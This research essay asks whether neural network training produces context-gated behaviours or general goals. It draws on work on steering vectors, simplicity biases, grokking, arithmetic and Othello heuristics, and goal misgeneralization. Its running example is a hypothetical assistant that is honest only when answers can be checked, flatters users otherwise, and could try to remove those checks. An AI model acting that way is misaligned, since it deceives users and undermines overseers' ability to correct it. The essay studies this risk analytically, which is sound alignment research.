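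The remaining disagreement was over what does the translating. The sceptic thought the planner itself does it, starting from a wish to be a winner and working down to winning at chess, then winning this game, then making a particular move, with no sharp line between goals and plans. The starting point could be a generator of goals, but the sceptic regarded that as an odd special case.

The difference is easier to see in how an agent treats the situations themselves. Suppose two assistants answer honestly when users can check the answer and flatter them when they can't. The first does this because it always wants approval, so it has a reason to make its answers harder to check, since it could then flatter safely more often. The second has a generator that makes honesty its goal whenever F is present, so it has no such reason while F is present. The two could give identical answers in every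 conversation, but only the first would try to get rid of the checks.

The same test works for games. An agent that wants to win would choose the game it plays best, but an agent that wants to win only once a game has started wouldn't care which game it played. So the dispute isn't only about words, although watching an agent answer a given set of questions or play a given set of games may not reveal which kind it is.

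The sceptic's summary is also more useful in some cases than in others. Knowing that an agent "wants to win" lets us predict what it will try to do in a game it has never played, but knowing that it "tells jokes near people and avoids cubes in blue rooms" doesn't let us predict anything about a third situation. It makes sense to call the generator a goal when a short description covers the known cases and also gets new ones right.

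### Building a gate by hand

Engineers have built gates of this kind into trained language models. A *steering vector* is a vector added to a network's activations to change its behaviour. A suitable one can make a model refuse requests, but on its own it makes the model refuse harmless ones too. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the refusal vector conditional. They compared a model's activations on different sets of prompts to find a direction associated with a particular subject. They then added the refusal vector only when a new prompt's activations matched that direction closely enough to pass a threshold.

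This allowed them to impose rules such as "if the prompt is about hate speech or adult content, refuse" without changing any of the model's weights. Like the hidden unit, such a rule consists of a direction to read, a threshold and a direction to write. Even if the refusal vector differs at each of ten layers, the rule needs only 11 vectors. With d = 4,096, that is about 45,000 numbers, or six millionths of the parameter count of an 8-billion-parameter model.

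The method is good evidence that a comparison and a few directions are enough to make an existing behaviour conditional. But people chose the condition and ran the check from outside the network, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would produce a similar mechanism. Refusal is also an easy behaviour to trigger, because fine-tuning has already taught chat models to refuse some requests and the vector only has to set off that response. Switching a long-term aim on and off this way would be more impressive.

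### What the count leaves out

The 8,193 parameters implement only the gate, not the behaviour it triggers. Telling a joke requires language, some knowledge of people and a sense of timing, which together probably take up far more of the network. A model trained on a large part of the internet has these abilities before any training on rewards. An agent that starts from random weights and learns only from reward has to develop the detector, the behaviour and the connection between them at the same time. The argument that gates take little to add is therefore much stronger for language models than for agents that learn a single game from scratch.

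Detecting the context can also be complex. Most networks that deal with people probably have a feature for whether someone is nearby. Whether people could still correct a mistake is much harder to detect, because it depends on who is watching, what they can access and how quickly the damage would spread. If no existing feature captures this, K(F) is large, and a network might rely on a simpler substitute, such as whether the prompt looks like a test.

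The feature also has to be computed before the layer that uses it. Information moves forward through the layers, so a unit in the tenth layer cannot respond to a feature that takes twenty layers to compute. A language model can partly get around this by writing out a conclusion and reading it back.

A gate and a behaviour may also be too little to count as a motivation. In the AXRP interview, Pope distinguishes values from other influences on planning partly by whether people endorse them, both in themselves and in each other. A programmer who is better at Python than at JavaScript might happily take a pill that improved their JavaScript until it was the stronger of the two, but would want to remain a good person. An agent's tendency to tell jokes might be more like the programmer's skill in Python, in that the agent would never act to protect it. Protecting it would require the agent to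 recognise threats to it and plan around them, and the count for a single gate includes neither ability.

Needing little capacity also doesn't make a gate likely to be learned. Any large language model has room for a gate that makes it answer in rhyme on Tuesdays, and it probably has features for both Tuesdays and rhyme. But nobody expects a model to do this unless something in its training encouraged it.

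## What gradient descent counts as cheap

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, not the number of weights or bits a gate needs, and in the honesty example the loss is the same for both policies. Calling a solution cheap is shorthand for saying that training reaches it often. Theory or experiments must show how any particular measure of cheapness relates to how often that happens. Researchers use at least five measures, which don't all favour the same policy: program length, number of parameters, parameter norm, volume of parameter space and speed of learning.

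### Program length in a network without loops

A policy's description length is the number of bits in the shortest program for it. "Be honest" usually has a shorter description length than "be honest when F is present", but only by the few dozen bits that specify the gate.

Some researchers think training does favour something close to short programs. *Deep learning as program synthesis* defends the hypothesis that deep learning performs a tractable form of program synthesis (an automatic search for programs that fit the data), though it describes this work as unfinished. Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, proves that adding layers to a simple layered machine moves the distribution of its outputs towards algorithmic probability, the chance that a randomly written program produces a given output. With still more layers, the machine only ever computes "true"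 or "false".

Turner objected in the 2022 discussion that a network is not much like a program in an ordinary programming language. Information passes through the layers once, so a single pass can't contain a loop. A program can search 20 moves ahead with one loop, but a network whose layers have separate weights needs 20 copies of the loop's contents. A gate needs only an "if", so the lack of loops makes planners harder to encode but doesn't affect gates. The objection is weaker for systems that can feed their output back in, as language models do when they write out their reasoning. Turner noted that his thought experiment assumed an agent with this kind of memory.

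Ivan Vendrov, who at first agreed with Wentworth, argued more broadly in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that program length ignores running time. The shortest program for sorting a list probably shuffles it at random until it is in order, which is useless for a long list. Human programmers often prefer short code because their own time is expensive. Training instead has to find the best use of a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each.

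Vendrov also thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome, which in humans holds less than a gigabyte, and this limit strongly favours short descriptions. Over-parameterised networks, which have more weights than they need to fit their data, face no such limit, although Vendrov allows that future training methods might introduce one. He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes, where training might well produce a search algorithm.

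Wentworth replied, much as he had to Turner, that a search need not list possible actions and check the consequences of each. He said that gradient descent is a general search method but relies very little on trying out candidates, and that people working on hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies. Vendrov answered that he would call such reasoning "not very search-like", because a person may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities. He added that by Wentworth's definition, even the standard method for solving linear equations seems to count as a search, though it never considers a wrong answer.

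Much of this exchange is about terminology, but Wentworth's reply does address the objection about running time, since a routine that considers a few well-chosen options could fit into a fixed number of layers. The reply gives no reason to think that such a routine is short, however, and the argument for shortness was most convincing for brute-force search. Vendrov's alternative is also fairly vague. He pointed to AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, as a capable strategist that very likely doesn't consider many possibilities before it acts, but he offered no evidence from inside the network.

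### Parameter count and parameter norm

Parameter count is the easiest measure to apply to a gate, but it is only weakly connected to training because the loss has no term for the number of weights in use. The total size of a network doesn't seem to matter much either. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that widening a network with random weights did not affect the complexity of its outputs. A large model has billions of weights to spare, and a universal rule uses at most a few thousand fewer than a gated one.

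Parameter norm has a better claim to matter. The squared norm of a set of weights is the sum of their squares, and developers often add it to the loss, so that training minimises

L(θ) + μ‖θ‖²

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. Even without a penalty, gradient descent can prefer small norms. For logistic regression (a network with a single layer that sorts inputs into two classes), mathematicians have proved that when the classes are separable the weights turn towards the smallest ones that separate them by a given margin. Vendrov believes that deep networks generalise for a similar reason, and that low norm, rather than short description length, is what gradient descent selects for.

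Minimizing the norm of the weights can favour a unit that is only partly gated on F. Suppose a hidden unit with no threshold has to output 1 in every training situation. Each situation contains F and some property common to all text, and the network represents both with strength 1 along perpendicular directions. If the unit uses only one of them, its input weight must be 1, which gives a squared norm of 1. If it uses both with a weight of ½ each, the output is still 1 but the squared norm is only ½. With this smaller solution, the unit's output falls to ½ rather than 0 when F is absent.

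If F were represented three times as strongly as the other property, the smallest solution would have weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and the output without F would be 0.1, which is close to a full gate. So a preference for small norms favours relying on whatever is strongly and consistently present in the training data, whether or not it will be present later, rather than universal rules as such. This calculation leaves out the output weights and all other layers, and later layers could turn a half-strength signal into either behaviour.

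### Volume and the bias of random networks

Wentworth's argument relies on volume, the share of all possible weight settings that produce a policy, and *Reinforcement learning goal misgeneralization* applies this measure to the goals that agents learn. Unlike program length, volume counts every way of producing a policy, not only the shortest. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that a function can also be simple because very many programs compute it. Vendrov gave an example where the two measures differ completely. If a model is a single square matrix of weights, every setting computes a different function, so simple functions get almost no extra volume. The bias towards simplicity therefore has to come from redundancy, where many settings compute the same function.

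Deep networks have a lot of redundancy. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, ran an early version of the random-weights experiment that Mingard and colleagues later adapted, with the same seven yes-or-no inputs and up to ten billion sets of weights. The r-th most common function had a probability close to

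P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸)

This gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The researchers estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions were simple, whether the researchers measured simplicity by how well the list of outputs compressed or by the length of the smallest logical formula.

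The result is about random weights, so it only matters for training if gradient descent behaves roughly like random sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent picks nearly uniformly among weight settings with no training error. Later evidence supports this assumption fairly well. Mingard and colleagues report that gradient descent and random sampling find functions with similar probabilities "to first order" across many datasets and architectures, and they confirmed this in their own seven-input system.

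The version of Mingard and colleagues' study published in *Nature Communications* in 2025 puts more emphasis on a balance that matters for gates. In a standard network, the preference for simple functions almost exactly cancels the growth in the number of complex ones, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. Likewise, under the formula for P(r), the functions ranked from 1,000 to 2,000 have about as much total probability as those ranked from one million to two million. A random network is therefore much more likely to compute a particular simple function than a particular complex one, even though simple functions as a group aren't much more likely than complex ones.

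Training data then rule out most of the complex functions, because most of them get some training example wrong. A policy whose gate was open in all 1,000 training situations gets none of them wrong, so the data don't rule it out and the earlier estimate still applies. Plain honesty has a far larger advantage in volume over any one gated policy than over all of them together.

These experiments used simple networks, and the bias depends on the network's design. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues gave many architectures random weights and measured how rapidly their outputs varied across a grid of inputs. Networks built from ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs, like the gate in the previous section) computed simple functions at any depth. Networks with some other activation functions computed more complex ones as they got deeper or their weights got larger. Residual connections, which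 carry a layer's input forward unchanged, made the functions simpler, while multiplying two signals together, as attention layers do, made them more complex. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, still produced simple sequences overall when given random weights, so the multiplication doesn't seem to outweigh the bias toward simplicity.

If the bias depends on the activation function, changing the function should change what a network learns. Teney and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiments. They found the standard bias harmful for tabular data, numerical prediction and arithmetic-like tasks where networks "grok", meaning they fit the training data long before they generalise. New activation functions could remove this delay. In other tests, several image features predicted the label equally well, and the activation function influenced which of them the network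 used. This is close to the honesty example because it suggests that a fairly small design choice can decide which feature a network relies on.

However, their measure of complexity is not very useful for the gate itself. It adds up the changes in a network's output along straight paths between training examples. If F is present at both ends of a path, it is normally present along the whole path, so the gate stays open. The two honesty policies then have the same complexity.

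### What singular learning theory adds

The volume argument in its simplest form treats every weight as either fixed or free. Singular learning theory, which AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep networks, handles the cases in between. It measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. If V(ε) is the volume of settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then roughly

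V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the *local learning coefficient*. A smaller λ means that more settings work nearly as well. Solutions with many such settings are degenerate, which in this context is usually an advantage.

Two networks with two weights each show how large the effect can be. In the first, the loss is w₁² + w₂², so both weights have to be near zero for the loss to be low. If each weight can range from −1 to 1, the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a small disc with an area of about 0.0003. In the second, the weights are applied one after the other, so only their product matters and the loss is (w₁w₂)². If one weight is near zero, the other can take any value. The settings with a loss below 0.0001 now form a cross with an area of about 0.22, some 700 times larger. λ is 1 for the first network and ½ for the second, even though they have the same number of weights.

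For a Bayesian learner with n training examples, the probability of ending up near a solution is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) · n^(−λ)

When two solutions have the same loss, a difference of ½ in λ changes their odds by a factor of √n, which is 1,000 for a million examples. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) connects λ to description length by proving that there is a code for neural networks whose excess length depends on λ. But *Simple versus Short* points out that the theory's measure of complexity isn't just description length, and that in one setting it includes a bias towards programs that correct their own errors as they run. A gate made of several redundant units could therefore occupy more volume than a minimal one, even though its description is longer.

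In the honesty example, a small λ shows that the flat region is easy to find, but it doesn't determine which behaviour will appear when F is missing. Suppose some units stay off whenever F is present. They never affect the training loss, so their output weights can take any value. One value produces flattery when F is missing and another produces something else, but all these networks belong to the same flat region and count towards the same volume.

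Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, tries to extend the theory to this problem by deriving an upper limit on a network's prediction error that also holds for inputs unlike the training data. But the limit applies to an idealised Bayesian learner, and because it covers only the total error, a particular gate could still fail.

One participant in the 2022 discussion agreed that training finds broad, flat regions, but thought that these usually contain varied bundles of heuristics with about the same loss, rather than functions with short descriptions. *Broad Basins and Data Compression*, the product of an eight-day project supervised by Wentworth, examines the opposite view, that regions are broad because compression has freed some of the weights. But even if compression always produces breadth, a highly redundant bundle of heuristics might occupy an equally broad region, and the argument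 gives no way to compare the two.

### Speed of learning

Training eventually stops, and gradient descent changes the weights little once the loss is low. Training may therefore end at the first low-loss solution it reaches, even if another solution occupies more volume in weight space.

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses gated deep linear networks mathematically. These networks pass signals through layers of weights with no activation function, but gates switch whole pathways on or off for each input. In the main example, a network has to learn to connect any of M kinds of input to any of M kinds of output. It could build a separate pathway for each of the M² combinations, or send them all through a shared middle layer. Both can reach zero error.

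Sharing is faster because a shared weight gets a push from every combination that uses it. If P combinations share a pathway, its middle layer learns at the rate

τ dB₂/dt = (P / M²) · B₁² · [S − B₂B₁²D]

where B₂ is the strength of the middle layer, B₁ that of the outer layers, τ a time constant, and S and D describe the data. The term in square brackets is the error that remains. With ten kinds of input and ten of output, a fully shared middle layer initially learns 100 times faster than a dedicated one, if both start with the same weights. By the time the dedicated pathways get going, the shared one has removed most of the error.

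Saxe and colleagues found that the network reliably learned the shared solution once they trained it on about 40% of the combinations, and it could then handle combinations it had never seen. They got similar results on photographs and handwritten digits, with up to 10,000 combinations of rotated inputs and rearranged outputs. But this only worked when the initial weights were small. With large initial weights, networks learned the training combinations perfectly and failed on the others. It's unclear which case a language model resembles at the start of fine-tuning, since its weights are no longer random.

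This supports the claim that contexts share the machinery between input and output, which is narrower than the claim that the network learns context-independent rules. The gates in these networks are part of the data, so the network doesn't have to learn them. They also remain in the winning solution, where they select which input and output to connect. The shared machinery resembles Wentworth's general problem-solver and is compatible with a different goal in each context.

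The race also doesn't favour plain honesty when F never varies. If F is an input that always equals 1 in training, the gradient for a weight that reads F equals the gradient for the unit's threshold term b, because each adds a constant to the same sum. Plain gradient descent therefore changes both by the same amount at every step, and half of the learned response ends up depending on F, as in the calculation for the smallest norm. If F were absent in half of the situations and honesty still earned reward there, b would be updated twice as often as the weight on F, and the universal rule would have the advantage that Saxe and colleagues describe.

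Heuristics can also have an advantage because they start to help sooner. Turner suggested, with low confidence, that early contextual heuristics might deprive a search process of gradients. A rule like "if near a person, then tell a joke" can start to earn reward long before a planner has enough working parts to be useful. The term in brackets in the equation shrinks as soon as anything reduces the error, so whether a planner can still develop depends on whether the heuristics leave enough error to train it.

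### Testing the measures on a gate

Program length is the hardest of these measures to test, because no general algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program. Compression gives an upper bound, but that bound could easily be off by more than the few dozen bits at issue. Norm is much easier to test. Researchers can train a gated and a universal solution to the same loss, compare their weight norms, and check how much random noise in the weights each tolerates. The noise test also roughly estimates local volume, and sampling methods can estimate λ.

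To test the role of speed, one could vary the share of training situations in which F is absent and record when the dependence on F disappears. If the race account is right, even a modest share should remove the dependence, provided those situations require the same behaviour.

Researchers could test the role of volume directly in the seven-input system. One input would be F, and the training set would contain only the 64 patterns in which F is on, with answers that depend on the other six inputs. Of the 2⁶⁴ ways to complete the function, exactly one ignores F. The researchers would draw random networks that fit the 64 patterns, train others by gradient descent, and count how many in each group give the same answers with F off as with F on. If nearly all of them did, the bias toward universal rules would be strong even without any reward for universality. Such a network is far too small to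 contain a planner, so the test would apply only to the gate.

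## How the cost grows with the number of contexts

One gate uses about a millionth of an 8-billion-parameter model, but a policy made entirely of gates may need a great many. Suppose there are N contexts, a gate for each one costs c parameters, and a general mechanism that copes with all of them costs G. The gates cost N·c in total, while the general mechanism costs G however many contexts there are. The general mechanism is therefore cheaper once

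N > G / c

With c = 8,193 parameters per gate, a million separate gates need about 8.2 billion parameters, slightly more than the whole model has. Nobody knows G, the number of parameters a planner with a goal needs. If G were 1% of the model's parameters, the crossover would come at about 9,800 contexts, and if it were 10%, at about 98,000.

Measuring sizes in bits leaves the crossover, G/c, unchanged if the gates and the planner shrink by the same factor. A million gates at 42 bits each take 42 million bits, or 0.03% of the model's storage. But a planner also has a shorter description than its raw weights, so the comparison has to use bits for both.

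The general mechanism probably needs some parameters for each context too, which is a more serious complication. For example, a planner has to understand traffic to work out that it should look both ways before crossing a road, but a person with the habit of looking doesn't. If the planner needs g extra parameters per context that a habit doesn't need, the crossover moves to N = G/(c − g). It doubles if g is half of c, and if g is as large as c, the general mechanism never uses fewer parameters.

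### Fewer gates than situations

N is the number of gates, and one gate can cover a huge number of situations. "If near a person, then tell a joke" applies in every room and to every person. A million situations may also be combinations of just 20 yes-or-no features, which give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If each feature changes behaviour in its own way and the changes add up, 20 gates handle all of them with about 164,000 parameters. If every pair of features also needs a gate, the total is 210 gates and 1.7 million parameters, only 0.02% of the model. The network needs a million gates only if each combination needs a response unrelated to the others.

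A policy can also combine a general rule with k gated exceptions, which takes G + k·c parameters. If G is 80 million, 100 exceptions add about 1%. A preference for fewer parameters still counts against any exception that training doesn't require, but this penalty doesn't grow with the number of contexts the rule covers. So the crossover is a good argument against a policy made only of narrow gates, but a much weaker one against a goal with exceptions.

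### A crossover that researchers measured

Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a crossover of this kind in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), while trying to explain grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and generalising. They mostly used addition that wraps around at 113, as hours do on a clock, so that 100 + 20 = 7. A small transformer can memorise the sums in its training set or learn a trigonometric method that works for all 12,769 possible sums.

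"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" proposes that the memorising circuit is quicker to learn but the general one is more efficient, because it produces equally confident answers with a smaller parameter norm. With a penalty on the weights, the network first learns the memorising circuit and then gradually shifts norm to the general one. Each new example adds to what the memorising circuit must store, while the general circuit already gets it right. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising requires a smaller norm than generalising.

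To measure memorisation and the general method separately, they trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that over 95% of the strength of their outputs came from the trigonometric method. For a given level of confidence, the norm of the memorising networks rose with the size of the dataset, while the norm of the general networks stayed flat. The norm also depended heavily on the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising networks had a smaller norm than the general ones.

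The theory also made a new prediction, that a network that already generalises should go back to memorising if its training continues on a dataset below the crossover size. The researchers observed this. As they reduced the dataset, test accuracy fell sharply from high to near zero, at a point that did not depend on the strength of the weight penalty. They also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, somewhat above their estimate of the crossover. At least six clearly settled on a mixture of the two circuits, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%.

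Whether a mixture can last depends on how the squared norm grows with a circuit's strength. In a simplified model with κ layers, a circuit of strength w has a squared norm proportional to w^(2/κ). With one layer this is w², so the total is smallest when the work is split between circuits, as in the earlier example of a unit that was half gated on F. With three layers, doubling a circuit's strength raises its squared norm by only about 60%, so the total is smallest when the more efficient circuit does all the work. Depth may therefore make training more likely to settle on either a gated or a general solution, though six real networks had mixtures, which suggests some caution about the simplified model.

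Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking sometimes happens without any weight penalty, so their account is incomplete. It also assumes two clusters of solutions with nothing in between, which matters more here. Memorising is the extreme case of a context-bound policy, in which every example has its own gate. Contextual heuristics fall between memorising and a general solution, since each covers many examples. Their cost should rise only when new data include cases that the existing heuristics get wrong.

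### Arithmetic in language models

Ordinary addition is a good place to look for such intermediate solutions because it has a short, well-known general method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic problems with answers up to about 1,000 in four language models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They replaced the output of one hidden unit (a neuron) at a time with its output on a different problem, and recorded how much this changed the answer. About 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough for each of the four operations.

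Most of these neurons appeared to follow narrow rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to particular digits. No single rule identifies the answer, 158, but together they raise its score the most. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one type of rule.

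There are about half a million ways to add two whole numbers without exceeding 1,000, so the 3,200 neurons that implement these heuristics amount to about one for every 150 problems. Using one neuron per problem would take roughly as many hidden units as the whole model has. The 3,200 neurons hold about 0.5% of the model's parameters, although they rely on earlier layers to encode the two numbers.

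Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems they should help with by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced it less on other problems. In Pythia, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of training, the heuristics formed gradually from early on, and the researchers found no sign of a different mechanism preceding or replacing them. So there was nothing like grokking, even though addition has a far shorter general rule than any human motivation does.

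The evidence for each rule is weaker than a reader might infer from the 91% figure. A neuron counted as a match if the rule predicted 60% of the problems that activated it most, and the researchers drew up the list of rules after looking at what the neurons did. They also note that these models treat a number like 226 as a single unit, which makes it hard to calculate one digit at a time, as children learn to do. A model that reads digits separately might use a different method.

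Researchers also disagree about whether this is a bag of heuristics. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had used, on sums of numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number by its size and by its position on four circles, with circumferences of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of 10, for example, the position gives the last digit. To add two numbers, a model can rotate around each circle, like adding hours on a clock. This is a general method, closely related to the one that small networks learn when they grok.

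This description takes only nine numbers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark substituted it for one model's actual activations, it kept most of their effect on the answer (7.2 out of 8.3 on the paper's scale). It worked less well on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, where it did worse than a generic nine-number summary of the activations.

The two accounts may describe the same neurons at different levels. A neuron that responds to even numbers detects a position on the circle of 2, and one that responds to a last digit detects a position on the circle of 10. Thousands of apparent heuristics could therefore be parts of one clock. Nikankin and colleagues think such periodic features are only part of a more complex mechanism, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) lists a unified understanding as an open problem. This complicates the cost argument,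 because N depends on whether we describe the network as 3,200 gates or as one general method with 3,200 parts.

Later work makes the gates look less tied to their contexts. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as plain sums, Python code and word problems. The three lists of important neurons overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 in each layer. These shared neurons mostly followed the same types of rule in all three formats, so the models don't need a separate set of heuristics for each one.

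When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one fixed more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The copied activations come from layers where the right answer is already present, so the copying may fix errors just by supplying the answer. Still, the result shows that the shared neurons can deliver an answer in any of the formats.

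### Othello

Analyses of a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello reach a similar result. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. This rule is short, but a 25-million-parameter transformer trained on random legal games seems to store many local versions of it. A 2024 interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, counts 1,036 board patterns that can make a move legal and identifies 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for one square almost perfectly. In the three layers that do most of this detection, such neurons covered about 75% of the patterns.

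This network had plenty of room for 610 neurons, which make up only about 2.5% of its parameters. The report acknowledges that the network might also have learned a single succinct algorithm, and suggests that a smaller network might have to learn one.

Commenters on the report doubted that a general rule would be more compact for this kind of network. Because the network has no loops, it would need a separate copy of any general line-checking routine for every square. Following the pieces as they change sides takes up to 60 steps, one for each move, but the network has only eight layers. So G is not fixed here but grows with the number of places where the rule applies, and the bag of heuristics may be close to the most compact solution available. One commenter added that if a short description could generate the whole list of heuristics, the list might count as a parallel algorithm.

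In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) checked how much of the network works like this by fitting a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained at least 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced those neurons with their trees.

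They then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. Excluding squares near the centre, the probability of the move fell to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% where a different pattern did. A difference in this direction was expected, but in most positions the probability did not fall that far, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues also cite work that found circuits for tracking captured pieces across the whole board, which can't be reduced to local rules. So about half of one layer is a bag of heuristics, and the rest of the network is harder to classify.

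### How data and timing affect the choice of rule

In arithmetic and Othello, the heuristics and the general rule mostly agree, so it is hard to see which one the network would follow if they disagreed. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) built a case where they do disagree in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained networks to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In every training question, moving the first auxiliary and moving the main one gave the same result, but in the test sentences the results differed. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while moving the main one produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

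A second task, in which the networks only had to repeat statements, determined which rule they learned. If those statements included clauses in the middle of a sentence, like "who doesn't sing", networks strongly favoured the correct grammatical rule. Without such statements, none of the networks from 50 random starting points learned it, though all of them scored 100% on ordinary test questions. A network that has to process complex sentences anyway presumably learns to represent their structure, so it needs to learn little more to apply the grammatical rule.

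When the researchers mixed both kinds of statement, the networks whose behaviour settled down applied one rule to every test question. They scored either 100% or 0%, and which rule they applied depended on chance. Other networks kept switching back and forth during training. The settled networks are some of the better evidence for the compression side, because they could have used one rule for some sentences and the other for the rest, and nothing in the training questions penalised that. When there were few distinct sentence structures, though, networks memorised individual patterns and learned neither rule.

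When the data require exceptions, we can see which part the network learns first. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs differed in three features, such as the shape of their wings. One feature gave the right answer for six of the eight possible bugs, and the other two were exceptions. The researchers also trained 207 small networks, one on each person's exact sequence of 240 trials.

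Among people who saw the bugs in random order, 48% were following the simple rule alone by the third of five blocks, and 25% were following the rule with its exceptions. In the first block, the group got only 44% of the exceptions right, which is worse than guessing, as one would expect if they were applying the rule to every bug. The networks also learned the rule before the exceptions. They typically passed 60% accuracy after 48 trials on the bugs that followed the rule and after 144 on the exceptions, and five of 63 never reached that level on the exceptions. The networks resemble people partly because the researchers chose the learning rate and the amount of noise to match human accuracy.

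The order of the examples strongly affected how many people ended up with the full policy. When the exceptions came in gradually, 65% did, compared with 44% for random order and 19% when the exceptions became rarer and then disappeared. Rubruck and colleagues' explanation is that learning the simple rule leaves the other two features barely represented in the network's hidden layer, so the gradients for using them are weak. In a second experiment with 1,027 people, the gradual order helped more after practice on a one-feature rule than after practice on a rule that needed two.

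A gate for an exception takes very few parameters, but a network may learn it slowly if earlier training has removed the feature the gate depends on. A large language model is less likely to have this problem, since predicting text requires representing many features.

Networks can learn an even simpler policy before the rule. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks often begin by giving the same average answer to every input, and proved that this must happen in a simplified class of networks with adjustable thresholds. Every example adjusts the threshold, but only some adjust the weights for a particular feature. So networks in these studies tended to start with behaviour that ignores context and add conditions where errors remained. As in the race between pathways, this learning order gives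 plain honesty no advantage if F never varies in training.

### Right answers and goals

Addition has a right answer for every pair of numbers, so each new problem can expose a bad heuristic, and a set of narrow rules has to grow as the problems become more varied. Training puts this pressure on goals only where it rewards or penalises something. Another thousand questions that users can check would give a memorising network more to store, but would not enlarge the single gate in "be honest when F is present". The crossover is therefore evidence against an agent with thousands of separately learned habits, but provides very little evidence about an agent with one hidden condition.

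A task like addition also has a guaranteed general solution. With motivations, there may be no simple human value that fits the rewards from many graders in many settings. The objective of doing whatever earns reward does fit them all by construction, and it needs no new gates as the number of contexts grows, provided the agent can work out what each grader rewards. The crossover argument is probably strongest for this objective and much weaker for honesty, which fits the training data only as long as graders reward honest answers.

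A bag of heuristics also doesn't imply a bag of goals. All 3,200 arithmetic neurons help produce the right answer, so in a sense they serve a single aim, and an agent could likewise pursue one goal through thousands of narrow rules. Wentworth's general planner is the opposite case, one method that could serve many goals. The findings on arithmetic and Othello are about how networks compute an answer. They make it more plausible that a network would run on messy heuristics, but they don't settle what goals it would have.

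A version of the DeepMind experiment could come closer to testing motivation. Researchers could choose one goal, work out the behaviour that best serves it in many kinds of situation, and train networks to produce that behaviour, varying the number of kinds of situation from ten to 100,000. They would then test each network in new kinds of situation where none of the trained habits would produce the best behaviour. If compression works as Wentworth expects, networks should start to get the new situations right once the number of kinds in training passes some threshold, and that threshold should be higher for goals that are harder to compute.

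## Evidence from agents trained by reinforcement learning

Several groups have trained agents on simple games and then tested them in situations they never met in training. Some of these agents show *goal misgeneralization*, meaning they remain competent but pursue the wrong objective. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish goal misgeneralization from ordinary failures to generalise, where an agent gets stuck or acts at random.

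Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

*Reinforcement learning goal misgeneralization* interprets this as a sign that training favours simple goals, since "go to the end of the level" probably takes fewer neurons than "pick up the coin and go to the end". A reply to it suggests that the order in which an agent learns may matter more. Moving right helps from the first step of every level, so the agent could learn it long before it learned anything about coins. The result fits both explanations, but it has little bearing on gates, because the agent learned one goal that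 applies in every level ("go right") instead of another ("get the coin").

It isn't clear that the agent had a single goal. Like many agents, it had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right, away from the positions its critic rated highest.

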